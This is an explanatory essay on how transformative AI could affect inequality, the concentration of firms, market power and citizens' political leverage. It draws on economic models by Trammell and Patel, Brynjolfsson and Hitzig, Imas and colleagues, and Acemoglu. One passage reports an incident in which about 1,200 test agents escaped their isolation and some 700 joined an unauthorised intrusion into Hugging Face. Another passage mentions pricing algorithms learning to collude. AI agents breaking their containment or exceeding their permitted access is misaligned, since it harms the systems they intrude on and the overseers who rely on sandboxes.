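Trammell and Patel mostly treat capital as one thing. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate hardware from software, and this changes who gets rich. In their framework, every machine, from a lathe to a data centre, needs instructions, which can come from a human mind or from AI. Hardware and instructions are gross complements. Overall inequality then depends on the share of income that goes to each of the three inputs and on how unequally people own each one. In symbols,

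σ² = π_K²·σ_K² + π_H²·σ_H² + π_A²·σ_A² + overlap terms,

where *K* is hardware, *H* is human thinking and *A* is AI software. Each π is an input's share of income, and each σ² measures how unequally people own that input, as the variance of its logarithm. The overlap terms are larger when the same people own a lot of everything. Human thinking is the most evenly spread, since everyone has exactly one brain. Hardware is more concentrated, and AI software is the most concentrated because a handful of companies own the best models.

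Suppose the spread, σ, is 0.7 for human thinking, 2 for hardware and 3 for software. If the same people earn the most from all three, the overall spread is the average of the three, weighted by income shares. The figures below are invented to illustrate the framework.

| Stage | Human thinking | Hardware | AI software | Overall spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 65% | 35% | 0% | 1.2 |
| Software boom | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2.4 |
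| Afterwards, if essential work still needs people | 65% | 35% | 0% | 1.2 |
| Afterwards, if AI can do all essential work | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 |

Growiec and colleagues apply the framework to three stages of AI. When AI is only a tool, more software does little without more people to use it, so software's share of income rises and then shrinks towards zero. Inequality also rises, then returns towards its level before AI. When AI can do some essential tasks alone, the rise may last longer, but people move into the remaining tasks, where their work is scarce and well paid, and inequality again falls back. Transformative AI changes the outcome because human thinking is no longer essential. Anyone can copy software onto whatever hardware is available, so hardware becomes the bottleneck and its share of income approaches 100%. Inequality may temporarily exceed its eventual level if income from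 software is high during the transition.

On this account, the lasting fortunes would go to the owners of chips and robots, and AI laboratories would do well only for a time. Trammell and Patel expect start-ups built around AI to gain the most, although they note that most of the gains from a new technology usually go to other people, as when railways mostly enriched those who traded the goods that the trains carried. Who gains depends on competition. If good AI models are easy to copy or imitate, their price will fall and hardware owners will collect the income, but a company that keeps a model nobody can match can go on charging for it. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave monopoly power out of the framework, so it cannot settle which of these will happen.

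They also assume that ownership of each input stays as concentrated as it is at the start, so the framework covers the jump in inequality but rules out endless widening. A smaller flaw is that the formula uses the logarithm of wealth, which is undefined for the roughly one in four Americans who have no wealth or are in debt. Growiec and colleagues avoid this problem in a second version based on incomes.

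In one scenario, AI systems keep the income they earn, which affects a country's people as if foreigners owned the AI. The human economy shrinks as a share of the whole, and people as a group receive almost none of the growth. Inequality among people could still fall, so measuring it alone could be misleading.

### Why the gap might keep widening

Trammell and Patel use 0.95 to illustrate where the income Gini might settle after the jump. It would stay there if everyone saved the same share of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses. Inequality would keep growing only if people had lasting differences, such as in their saving rates or returns.

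Take two families that each have $1 million and whose only income is a 10% annual return. The thrifty family saves 90% of its income, so its fortune grows by 9% a year. The other family saves 50%, so its fortune grows by 5%. After 50 years the thrifty family has about $74 million and the other about $11.5 million, a ratio of about 6.5. The ratio would multiply by 6.5 again over the next 50 years. With a 30% return, which is plausible if growth is explosive, the thrifty family would have about 143 times as much as the other after the first 50 years.

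Nobody in this example is poor, and the family that saves half its income spends more than the thrifty one for the first 43 years. For this reason, some economists care more about inequality in spending than in wealth. During those years, the thrifty family's advantage is in what it controls.

Differences in returns would have a similar effect. Many of the fastest-growing companies stay private while they grow, so only founders, early employees and large investors benefit directly. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of secret technology, which small investors cannot easily value. They also expect companies to have less reason to go public as wealth concentrates, because small investors would have little money to offer.

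By June 2026, Trammell was less worried about this. In the interview with Patel, he guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier for ordinary people, partly because AI could make public companies' required disclosures cheaper. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in mid-2026, which made Musk the world's first trillionaire, according to The Spokesman-Review. Ordinary investors could then buy shares, but the gains from the company's earlier growth had already gone to its private owners.

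In the same interview, Imas said the question is whether AI will be more like electricity or social media. Electricity companies never captured most of the value electricity created, so someone with shares in a broad range of businesses would have gained some of it. Social media platforms kept much more of the value they created. If freely available AI models stay only a few months behind the best ones, AI looks more like electricity, and an index fund (which buys a small piece of every large listed company) would give people a reasonable stake. That would narrow the gap in returns but do nothing for people with no money to invest.

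### Would fortunes really last?

Great fortunes have usually broken up because new entrepreneurs overtake old money, heirs squander what they inherit and philanthropists give it away. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would weaken the first two of these forces. If AI systems started the new companies, the profits would go to whoever already owned the AI. Young people could no longer build up savings from wages, so their wealth would depend on what their parents passed on to them. A family that spent its fortune would have almost no way to earn it back.

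Investment mistakes could also become rarer if everyone had excellent AI advice, but people would still choose how much risk to take. Trammell and Patel point to the Kelly rule, an investment formula that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Someone who puts everything into risky ventures will eventually go bust, and someone who holds only safe assets will fall behind. If people had equal saving and equal opportunities, those who invested roughly by the Kelly rule would almost certainly own nearly everything, given enough time.

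Imas is more doubtful that the rich would keep accumulating. He told Patel that industrial magnates have historically wanted admiration and have spent their money on things like libraries. He also expects rich people to spend more if returns on capital fall. Trammell replied that some people would keep saving to expand their influence, and some utilitarians would do so to fund the creation of vast numbers of happy beings. If even a few of them kept saving after everyone else had stopped, their share of total wealth would grow until it dominated. Imas conceded that he had no answer if wealth became concentrated enough for this to happen.

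Giving money away may not break up fortunes either. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year. That would use up most of a 6% return, but a foundation that earned 30% and spent only the minimum would still grow by about 25% a year. Patel thinks John D. Rockefeller's descendants could have been trillionaires if they had held a share of the whole economy, which was very hard to do before index funds.

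The historical record still supports the doubters, since no family or foundation has compounded its wealth at the market rate for centuries. Trammell and Patel attribute this to mistakes and squandering that AI could prevent, which is possible but untested. Their case is stronger for the first few decades than for a distant future in which a few savers own nearly everything. In those early decades, the jump and modest differences in saving could already make society much more unequal.

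### Saving up before the change

If people expected wealth to matter this much, they would start competing for it early. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this competition. In the model, there is some chance each year that transformative AI arrives and takes over all human work. AI workers then earn the wages that people used to earn, and households receive AI workers according to their wealth at that moment. In the baseline, a household with 10% more wealth than average gets 10% more AI workers. When the allocation is more sensitive to wealth, the same household might get 21% more.

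Households respond by saving about 80% of output, at least at first. One-year interest rates rise to about 10% under the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of when the technology will arrive, and to about 16% under forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus, compared with about 3% without the contest for AI labour. Rates rise because only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, so anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of their future claim and wants a higher rate in return. The extra saving also lowers the return on capital.

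No household gets ahead by saving more, because all households in the model are identical and save the same amount. Each ends up with an average share of AI labour and has consumed less than it wanted to. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which people acting in their own interest leave everyone worse off. Trammell and Patel advise readers who want to keep their place in the distribution to start accumulating capital as early as possible, but that advice fails in the same way if everyone follows it.

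Maresca acknowledges that the saving rate is extreme and that most households probably don't hold the beliefs of AI forecasters. The result also depends on a fixed supply of AI workers, which households receive only once. If people could keep buying more later, as they can with machines today, there would be less reason to rush. Because the households are identical, the model cannot show whether the race would widen inequality. It probably would, since people who spend nearly all their wages on rent and food have little left to save, while the rich could easily save more.

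### What if the rules changed?

In *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery objects to the scenario behind the argument. He finds it odd that AI could become so powerful while people still controlled it and the property laws of 2025 still applied. He would expect ideas about property to change a great deal if machines produced abundance. Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel also assume that humanity survives, that people remain the main owners of capital and can still make sensible decisions about it, and that everyone respects property claims however large they get.

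Mowshowitz thinks AI systems are the most likely owners. If they could hold property, the best investors would be AIs, and they would end up with most of the capital. If the law barred them from owning anything, it would be hard for them to do business. He also notes that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often lost their property. His argument is a serious objection to treating Trammell and Patel's essay as a forecast about the distant future, particularly the suggestion that the heirs of today's rich could own galaxies. It is a much weaker objection to the one-time jump, which could happen within a few decades under existing laws. Trammell and Patel present the essay as an exploration of what follows if Piketty's model holds in an automated economy, and they leave aside many other effects of AGI.

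Like Imas, Thompson expects people to keep paying for human work, from podcasts to art. If Thompson is right, the old correction still works, because as the rich accumulate more, they spend more on scarce human work and wages rise. But in podcasting, Thompson's favourite example, a few hosts can reach millions of listeners at almost no extra cost, so income from such work could be very unequal too.

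He adds that if AI can do everything, everyone could have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots. But people may be unable to buy what the economy can produce. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise relaxed about inequality, argues that someone with no capital and no saleable work would starve in a rich economy unless others gave them something, although a very small tax would prevent this.

Beyond that, Thompson thinks the worry about inequality is mostly about status, since people judge their lives by comparison with others. Mowshowitz says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing even if other people owned galaxies, but he does worry that wealth can buy political power. Trammell and Patel share that concern, and they see keeping power widely shared as the main reason to spread ownership of capital instead of only handing out the income from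 it.

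## Would economic decisions move into fewer hands?

Owning capital usually brings decision rights, the authority to choose how an asset, a worker or a firm is used. But owners can delegate those rights. Thousands of small shareholders can leave every choice to one headquarters, and a rich family can let its shop managers run the shops as they like. So even if wealth became as concentrated as Trammell and Patel expect, that alone would not determine how many people made the economy's decisions.

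The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument that economic decisions must stay dispersed. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied in 1945 that nobody could give the board that information. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as which lorry will travel half empty or which shop has stock to spare, and people often cannot put what they know into words. He therefore argued that the person on the spot should make the decisions. Hayek also doubted that any one mind could process so much information, a limit that Herbert Simon later developed into his theory of bounded rationality.

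Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI removes both obstacles.

### When should headquarters own the cafés?

One model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. Contracts cannot cover every eventuality, so the chain cannot write one that pays a manager for learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Everyone chooses how much effort to put in, then they bargain over the income. Ownership determines what each of them could earn if the bargaining broke down. A manager who owns nothing has no fallback, and so has less reason to make the effort than one who owns the café and its ovens and could carry on alone.

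Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the income by the Shapley value, which pays each of the three parties the average of what it adds when they arrive at the bargaining table in random order. Who should own the cafés depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters runs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value that a manager could realise without headquarters. If *v* is what a little extra effort adds when headquarters and one manager run one café, the manager earns the following from that effort.

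| Who is at the table when the manager arrives | Chance | If headquarters owns both cafés | If each manager owns one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not headquarters | 1/2 | 0 | α*v* |
| Headquarters alone | 1/6 | λ*v* | *v* |
| Everyone else | 1/3 | Same in both cases | Same in both cases |

Central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

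Headquarters always tries harder when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive, though it isn't necessary. If managers could realise 20% of the value alone, meeting the condition would require that running the cafés together make their effort at least 60% more valuable.

Hayek's point applies when each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a café without its manager, so the λ in the table becomes 1 and headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the cafés. Local ownership is therefore better whenever managers could achieve anything alone, however large the gains from coordination are.

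AI changes this result by making the knowledge transferable. Machine-learning systems can already learn skills from sales records, call transcripts and the recorded choices of expert workers, and find patterns that no manager has noticed. Once headquarters can acquire a café's knowledge along with its ovens, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

The other obstacle was processing capacity. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can follow only *K* of them closely. Central ownership is then more productive if

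λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, headquarters needs a multiplier of about 4.8 if it can follow only 25 cafés, but 1.2 is enough if AI lets it follow all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that transformative AI would bring larger firms, more concentrated industries and less discretion for local managers. Managers would also lose bargaining power, since they would have neither the café nor any knowledge that headquarters lacked, and people would have less reason to acquire skills. The model gives the direction of these changes but not their size, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α.

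Their evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central buyers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and the share of retail spending going to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

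All of this evidence concerns earlier information technology. It shows that companies will centralise decisions when computers make that practical, but retailing also changed for other reasons, such as the spread of national chains. Heavy IT spending was associated more with growth in firms' sales than in their headcount, so "larger firms" may not mean more employees.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several things that could keep decisions local. AI may handle rare situations poorly because they leave little data. Signals take time to travel, which matters for a drone in combat or a rover on Mars. Laws may require a licensed pilot or physician, and people may want a human judge. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, except where law or preference intervenes, though they say local decision-making may do well during a turbulent transition.

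### Could AI push decisions outwards?

In the published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb points out that much of a café chain's unwritten know-how is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work follows a manual. If AI makes know-how transferable, that knowledge could just as well move out of headquarters. A restaurant owner with transformative AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large company does, and might not need a chain.

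In the model, α would rise. If managers could realise 60% of the value alone instead of 20%, the multiplier that guarantees a win for the centre would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that this can happen, but think that strong interdependence between cafés would still favour the centre. The disagreement is therefore about the size of these effects, which neither side has measured.

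Goldfarb adds that AI lets one person do what used to take a department. He cites an innovation challenge in which individuals using AI matched teams without it. Online platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers the logistics, payments and analytics of a big retailer, and the sellers still make everyday choices such as what to sell. This is coordination without central management, but it has limits because the platform writes the rules and sets the fees.

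Goldfarb's argument depends on AI spreading widely. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI. He finds no specific reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter to expect transformative AI to spread less. For it to spread widely, he says, several competing models would have to survive, and rules permitting open models would help. He doesn't assume the result would be good, since wide access would also help people trying to launch cyberattacks or build weapons.

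Both sides cite a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that there will be billion-dollar companies with a single employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see one person making choices once spread across a whole workforce, whereas Goldfarb sees an individual who can compete with a corporation. Goldfarb's evidence is about AI that helps people, so his case is stronger for the coming years than for an economy in which machines can also spot the opportunity and run the restaurant, leaving the local owner with little to contribute except ownership.

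### What stops one firm from employing everyone?

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms stop growing, and economists have mostly answered that people are hard to coordinate. In a large organisation, messages lose detail as they pass from person to person, managers run out of attention, and employees pursue their own careers.

In October 2026 Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind applied this answer to AI in an essay, *The Economics of Intelligence*, and a working paper, *Organizing Intelligence*. They separate two abilities that most discussions of AI run together. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work well with others. In their example, a firm with *m* workers produces

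*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

per worker, where *L* is the team's competence and *c* is its average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of working together, which keeps growing as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker is highest when

*m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1.

Competence does not appear in this formula, so a team of geniuses has the same best size as a team of novices if they cooperate equally well. The best size is 6 workers when coordination is 0.75, about 16 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because every extra worker makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues call AI beyond that point "supercooperative". If the market is large enough, a single AI firm ends up supplying nearly all of it.

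AI could therefore improve for years with very little effect on firms and then reorganise an industry quickly. As AI approached the threshold, its growing competence could even make firms smaller, since a manager with AI agents needs fewer people. Well beyond the threshold, the giant firm would need fewer and fewer AI agents to meet its customers' demand.

Current systems are some way below the threshold, at which doubling the number of agents would double a team's output. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents raises output by about 40% to 60%. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents. In one set of tests, groups of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information when handing work over.

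The same paper describes an incident from July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated during cybersecurity tests found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown because the agents were not doing their assigned work, but it is also evidence that hundreds of agents can already organise themselves around a goal, even if it is the wrong one.

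They describe the scenarios as outcomes of a model, not forecasts, and list things that could prevent a single giant firm, including regulation, competition among AI providers and limits on capacity. Their model also doesn't address whether such a firm could raise its prices once its competitors had gone, which is one of the main reasons to fear it. In the model, rivals can always enter, firms earn no profit, and anyone can rent as many copies of the AI as they like at a fixed price, so the giant firm is just a very low-cost producer.

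### Would wages move first?

Imas summarised the project by predicting that AI will probably affect wages before market structure or employment. The working paper shows why with an invented economy of 14 people. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers with the opposite scores. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 at both but help teams work together.

A coder alone has a competence of only 1.8, because the formula penalises weak spots. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this combined competence mosaic intelligence. The 14 people form two firms of seven. Specialists earn 4.15 each and coordinators earn 2.41, in units where running one copy of an AI costs 1.

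Suppose an AI now arrives that is only as competent and cooperative as the average person working alone. Nobody loses a job, because the mixed human teams still produce far more per worker than the AI does. But firms can copy the AI without limit, so the price of the product falls from 0.30 to the AI's cost of about 0.20. Each human firm produces as much as before but has a third less money to share out. What happens next depends on whether the AI improves in competence or in cooperation.

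| Stage | Specialists | Coordinators | Who supplies the large market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Earn 4.15 | Earn 2.41 | Two human firms |
| AI matches the average person | Earn 2.90 | Earn 1.30 | Human firms and small AI firms |
| AI beats everyone at tasks but coordinates no better | Earn 0.39, in a small niche market | Earn 0.48, working with AI | AI firms, with human coordinators |
| AI passes the coordination threshold with modest task skills | Still employed, in the niche market | Some lose their jobs | One giant AI firm |
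| AI does both | Still employed, in the niche market | Unemployed | One giant AI firm |

Coordinators do worst on any test of individual skill, but they are the best-paid people in the third row because they raise the productivity of a team of highly capable machines that cooperate poorly. They lose this advantage when the machines learn to cooperate.

Job losses can be gradual or sudden. In one variation, a mixed firm steadily replaces its specialists as AI gets better at tasks. In another, humans work in their own firms and compete with AI-only ones. As AI coordination improves, pay at the human firms falls towards 1, which is what workers could earn elsewhere. At a coordination score of about 0.85, a copy of the AI, which also costs 1, starts to produce more than a specialist, and employment drops from twelve to zero. This happens well before the AI is supercooperative.

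Wages move first in these examples because workers accept any pay that beats their alternatives. In practice, employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff and may stop hiring instead. The early data that Imas and colleagues collect fit this pattern better. Employment of junior workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 7.7% to 19%, mostly through reduced hiring, while starting wages have fallen by 4.2%. Senior workers' jobs and pay have held steady or risen. These findings fit the model's account of which skills AI makes less scarce, but not its prediction that wages move first.

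The claim that firms will shrink before they grow has better support. Start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable ones, with lower shares of entry-level workers and managers. The larger firms Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe could still come later, or could already be forming if size is measured by sales rather than staff. Imas and colleagues want researchers to count rented computing as well as employees when measuring a firm's size. They also want tests of how much output rises when identical copies of an AI work together, since most benchmarks examine one system at a time.

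### Buying instead of managing

Coase also argued that a firm makes something itself when that is cheaper than finding a supplier, agreeing terms and enforcing the contract. If AI agents did the searching and contracting, firms might buy more of what they need instead of making it. Shahidi and co-authors explore this possibility in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter in the same NBER volume as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's. If using the market became almost free, there would be much less reason to have large firms.

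Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also expect agents to make markets cheaper to use, by researching products and checking prices on people's behalf. But most of their discussion of firms suggests that agents will favour larger ones. Agents inside a firm can exchange information almost instantly, and a designer can in principle build them not to shirk, so firms become cheaper to manage too. An AI that learns from its own work improves as the firm produces more, which favours firms that are already large. If skills learned in one industry carry over to others, the same firm can expand into many of them. In earlier work, Koh and two co-authors found that falling organisational costs can suddenly turn an economy of many specialists into one with a few conglomerates.

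The outcome therefore depends on whether AI lowers the cost of managing work in-house faster than the cost of buying it on the market. Markets are behind because they depend on institutions that don't yet exist for AI agents. A business that deals with an unfamiliar agent needs to know who is responsible if something goes wrong. Hadfield and Koh suggest registering each agent to a legally accountable person or company, or giving agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize. A firm that keeps the work in-house doesn't have to wait for these institutions.

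The number of firms may also overstate the number of independent decisions in an economy. In laboratory experiments, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate, and researchers have found the same pattern in a real market. Thousands of shops that consult the same AI model could make the same mistake at once, whereas the errors of thousands of shopkeepers deciding separately would partly cancel out. Hadfield and Koh compare this risk to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American shares in 15 minutes.

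Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast, unplanned market among AI agents to emerge, closely tied to the human economy. They think it could allow coordination on a new scale, but also risks financial instability and greater inequality. As a remedy, they consider deliberately designed markets, such as auctions that allocate resources fairly among agents. Whoever wrote the rules of such a market would hold a powerful position.

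### Who sells the AI?

Goldfarb's independent restaurant owner still has to get AI from a supplier. If only a few companies sell it, decisions about menus could be spread among many owners while income and the most important choices were concentrated.

The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton have modelled market power among AI suppliers and asked when adopting AI can lower welfare. An example with invented figures shows one way this could happen. A call centre pays its workers $30 an hour. An AI that does the same work costs $5 an hour to run, but its only supplier charges $28. For each hour of work switched to the AI, the firm saves $2, the displaced worker loses $10 by moving to a job that pays $20, and the supplier collects $23 above its running cost. The firm and the worker are together $8 an hour worse off, but the firm still switches because it compares only the price of the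 AI with the wage.

If rival suppliers drove the price down to $5, the firm would save $25 an hour, which is more than the worker loses. Since the technology and the job loss are the same in both cases, competition determines whether people who own no shares in AI companies could come out ahead. The worker would still do so only if the firm or its customers shared the gain.

Prices so far look more like the competitive case. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, so a capability priced at $28 today would cost about $2 in a year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best, so a company that overcharges for last year's abilities will lose customers. These facts count against a lasting monopoly on any particular capability. They are weaker evidence about the newest models, where a lead of even a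 few months could be worth a lot to a supplier whose customers are racing one another. The developers of open models could also stop releasing them.

The leading laboratories' revenues are a poor guide to market power, because a company can sell a great deal and still lose money on chips and research. Prices that stayed far above running costs while no new rivals appeared would be stronger evidence. Cost is a barrier to entry, and Hadfield and Koh note that universities and governments' own laboratories cannot afford to train the largest models. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the ten most valuable American companies make up about 38% of the stock market's value, twice the share in 2010, but that figure reflects investors' expectations and covers far more than AI.

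Control of compute would be harder to compete away than control of a model. A rival can imitate a model's abilities or download an open one, but running it takes chips, electricity and a data centre. Imas and colleagues assume that copies of an AI are available to everyone at a fixed rent. If a few firms owned most of the world's compute, they could raise that rent for everyone, including users of open models. The framework of Growiec and colleagues supports this concern, because almost all income in it eventually goes to hardware. In the call-centre example, a free model would not help the firm if the only data centre able to run it charged $28 an hour.

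## Would citizens keep political power if nobody needed their work?

Even if a few companies owned most of the world's compute, citizens could still elect governments to tax and regulate them. Many researchers doubt elections would be enough once people lost the leverage of being needed. Rulers need people in four main roles, and if AI could fill them all, people's influence could fade even if no law changed.

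| What rulers need | How people can use that need | What might replace people |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Strike, quit or emigrate | AI and robots |
| Taxpayers | Evade taxes, or demand a say in return for paying | Taxes on AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse orders or join a revolt | Automated surveillance and weapons |
| Officials | Delay, question or soften a policy | AI that drafts and applies the rules |

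### How good is the evidence?

History gives some support to the idea that rulers concede power to people they need. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their people for money and troops. They also think that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work they cite, found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. If governments built schools because they feared rebellion, the threat of unrest might protect people even after their work had lost its value.

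Workers have leverage today. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a 2024 strike by American dockworkers, who failed to get a total ban on automation but won protections against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and stopped studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. Both groups won concessions because employers could not yet replace them. Governments also still depend on workers for revenue. By Dorrell's figures, taxes on employment provided just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue.

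The evidence on policing comes mostly from China. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research which found that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition technology after civil unrest, and that it helped them suppress further unrest. People still did the policing, so the research shows that AI can make a police force more effective but not that it can replace one. The claim about officials is mostly conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems would not build their own power bases or refuse orders out of conscience, as human officials sometimes do.

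People might keep some leverage even if rulers needed them in only one of these roles, but they would not share it equally. A state with automated factories and a human army would mainly need its soldiers, so everyone else's leverage would depend on whether the soldiers took their side.

### When do the rich give way?

The best-known theory of why elites share power comes from Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. In a simple version of their model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority that can revolt. Let θ be the share of income that goes to the rich and μ the share of the economy that a revolt would destroy. The majority gets 1 − θ if it stays quiet and 1 − μ if it revolts and takes whatever is left. Revolt is worthwhile if

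θ > μ,

that is, if inequality exceeds the cost of revolt.

When there is a threat of revolution, the rich have to use force or make concessions. They could promise to share their income, but they have no reason to keep that promise once the threat has passed. Giving people the vote is more credible because it lets the majority set future taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why European elites extended the franchise in the nineteenth century, when the threat of revolution was real but came and went.

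AI could raise both sides of the condition. If almost all income went to owners of capital, θ would approach 1. Automated policing would make revolt more costly, mainly by making it more likely to fail. To include that risk, let *p* be the chance that a revolt succeeds, and suppose that people who try and fail lose everything. Revolt is then worthwhile if

*p* × (1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

Suppose the majority gets 60% of income, and a revolt that was certain to succeed would destroy half the economy and leave them the rest. People would not revolt, since 50% is less than 60%. Now suppose AI cuts the majority's share to 5% and surveillance cuts the chance of success to 20%. Revolt is now worthwhile, because it offers 10% on average. If surveillance cut the chance to 5%, revolt would offer only 2.5%, and the rich would not need to concede anything. We therefore can't predict what AI would do to democracy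 from the condition alone. The outcome depends on whether inequality or the power of the police grows faster, and nobody has reliable numbers for either.

Automation could also reduce what rebels lose by taking over, because they might be able to run a captured factory without its former managers. Owners could respond by making sure they can shut the machines down remotely.

### Would it be cheaper to share or to repress?

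Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, extend the theory to automation and reach a bleaker conclusion. In their model, each firm automates whenever that is cheaper, ignoring the fact that this makes revolt more likely. The chance that the existing regime survives is

(labour income ÷ capital income) ÷ β,

where β measures how rewarding it is to join a successful revolt. The government acts for capital owners and can limit automation, tax and spend, or repress. If limiting automation were its only tool, it would choose the level that made total wages as high as possible. Any extra profit would be useless to owners because it would raise the prize for revolt in the same proportion.

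The other two tools let owners automate more. Suppose machines do nearly everything, and the government spends a share τ of output on public services that people lose if they revolt. If each dollar of services is worth α dollars to the people who use them, the regime's chance of survival is ατ/β, and owners keep 1 − τ of output. Multiplying the two gives what owners can expect, which is highest when τ is one half. Repression instead costs a fixed share *R* of output and leaves a small chance χ of a successful revolt. Owners therefore do better with repression if

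(1 − χ)(1 − *R*) > α/(4β).

If α is 3 and β is 2, sharing gives the regime a 75% chance of survival and owners an expected 37.5% of output. If repression leaves a 5% chance of revolt, owners prefer it to sharing unless it costs more than about 60% of output. Even if sharing removed the risk of revolt, they would prefer repression at any cost below about 47% of output. Governments spend far less than that on police and soldiers.

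Repression becomes more attractive as automation advances because its cost stays a fixed share of output, while keeping people content through redistribution costs more and more. An economy can therefore start with generous redistribution and switch to repression once it has built up enough capital. A stronger threat of revolt also favours repression, because redistribution works best when the threat is weak. In an extension of the model that begins with a democracy, capital owners eventually support a coup.

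These results depend heavily on how the model assumes people decide whether to revolt. The reward for joining a successful revolt grows in step with capital income, so a richer economy is no easier to keep peaceful. But people who already live comfortably may not risk what they have for a share of someone else's fortune. If output were 50 times today's, 2% of it would equal everything the world now produces, and a small tax could keep everyone well off. Sharing would then take a smaller share of output as the economy grew. The model also assumes that the government cares only about capital owners, which leaves out much of what democracy is for.

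Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared displacement, while American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners. But the American miners could still stop the supply of coal, so their success is weak evidence of how people would fare if nobody needed their work.

### Why support people who produce nothing?

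Governments and employers also have financial reasons to treat people well. Schools produce workers who pay taxes, and perks keep skilled staff from leaving. If AI earned most of the revenue, spending on people would bring in much less. This argument is called the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts some oil states. It applies even to jobs that customers would rather leave to humans. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but a government that no longer needed educated workers would have less reason to pay for the school.

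Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, takes the argument to an extreme. A feudal lord treated his peasants badly but could not do without people to grow his food, keep his accounts and shoe his horses. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and build and clean its houses. The family no longer needs workers or customers, and because it sells nothing, there are no transactions to tax. Carvalho argues that an elite living like this would have no material reason to pay for a universal basic income (UBI) or public schools. He presents this as a worst case, not a forecast.

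The main objection is that rich countries already support millions of people whose work has little market value. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point to large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly, which they see as part of a self-enforcing arrangement. If one rich person evades taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him pay. The others keep paying because the same courts would punish them too. This arrangement doesn't require the people who receive the money to work.

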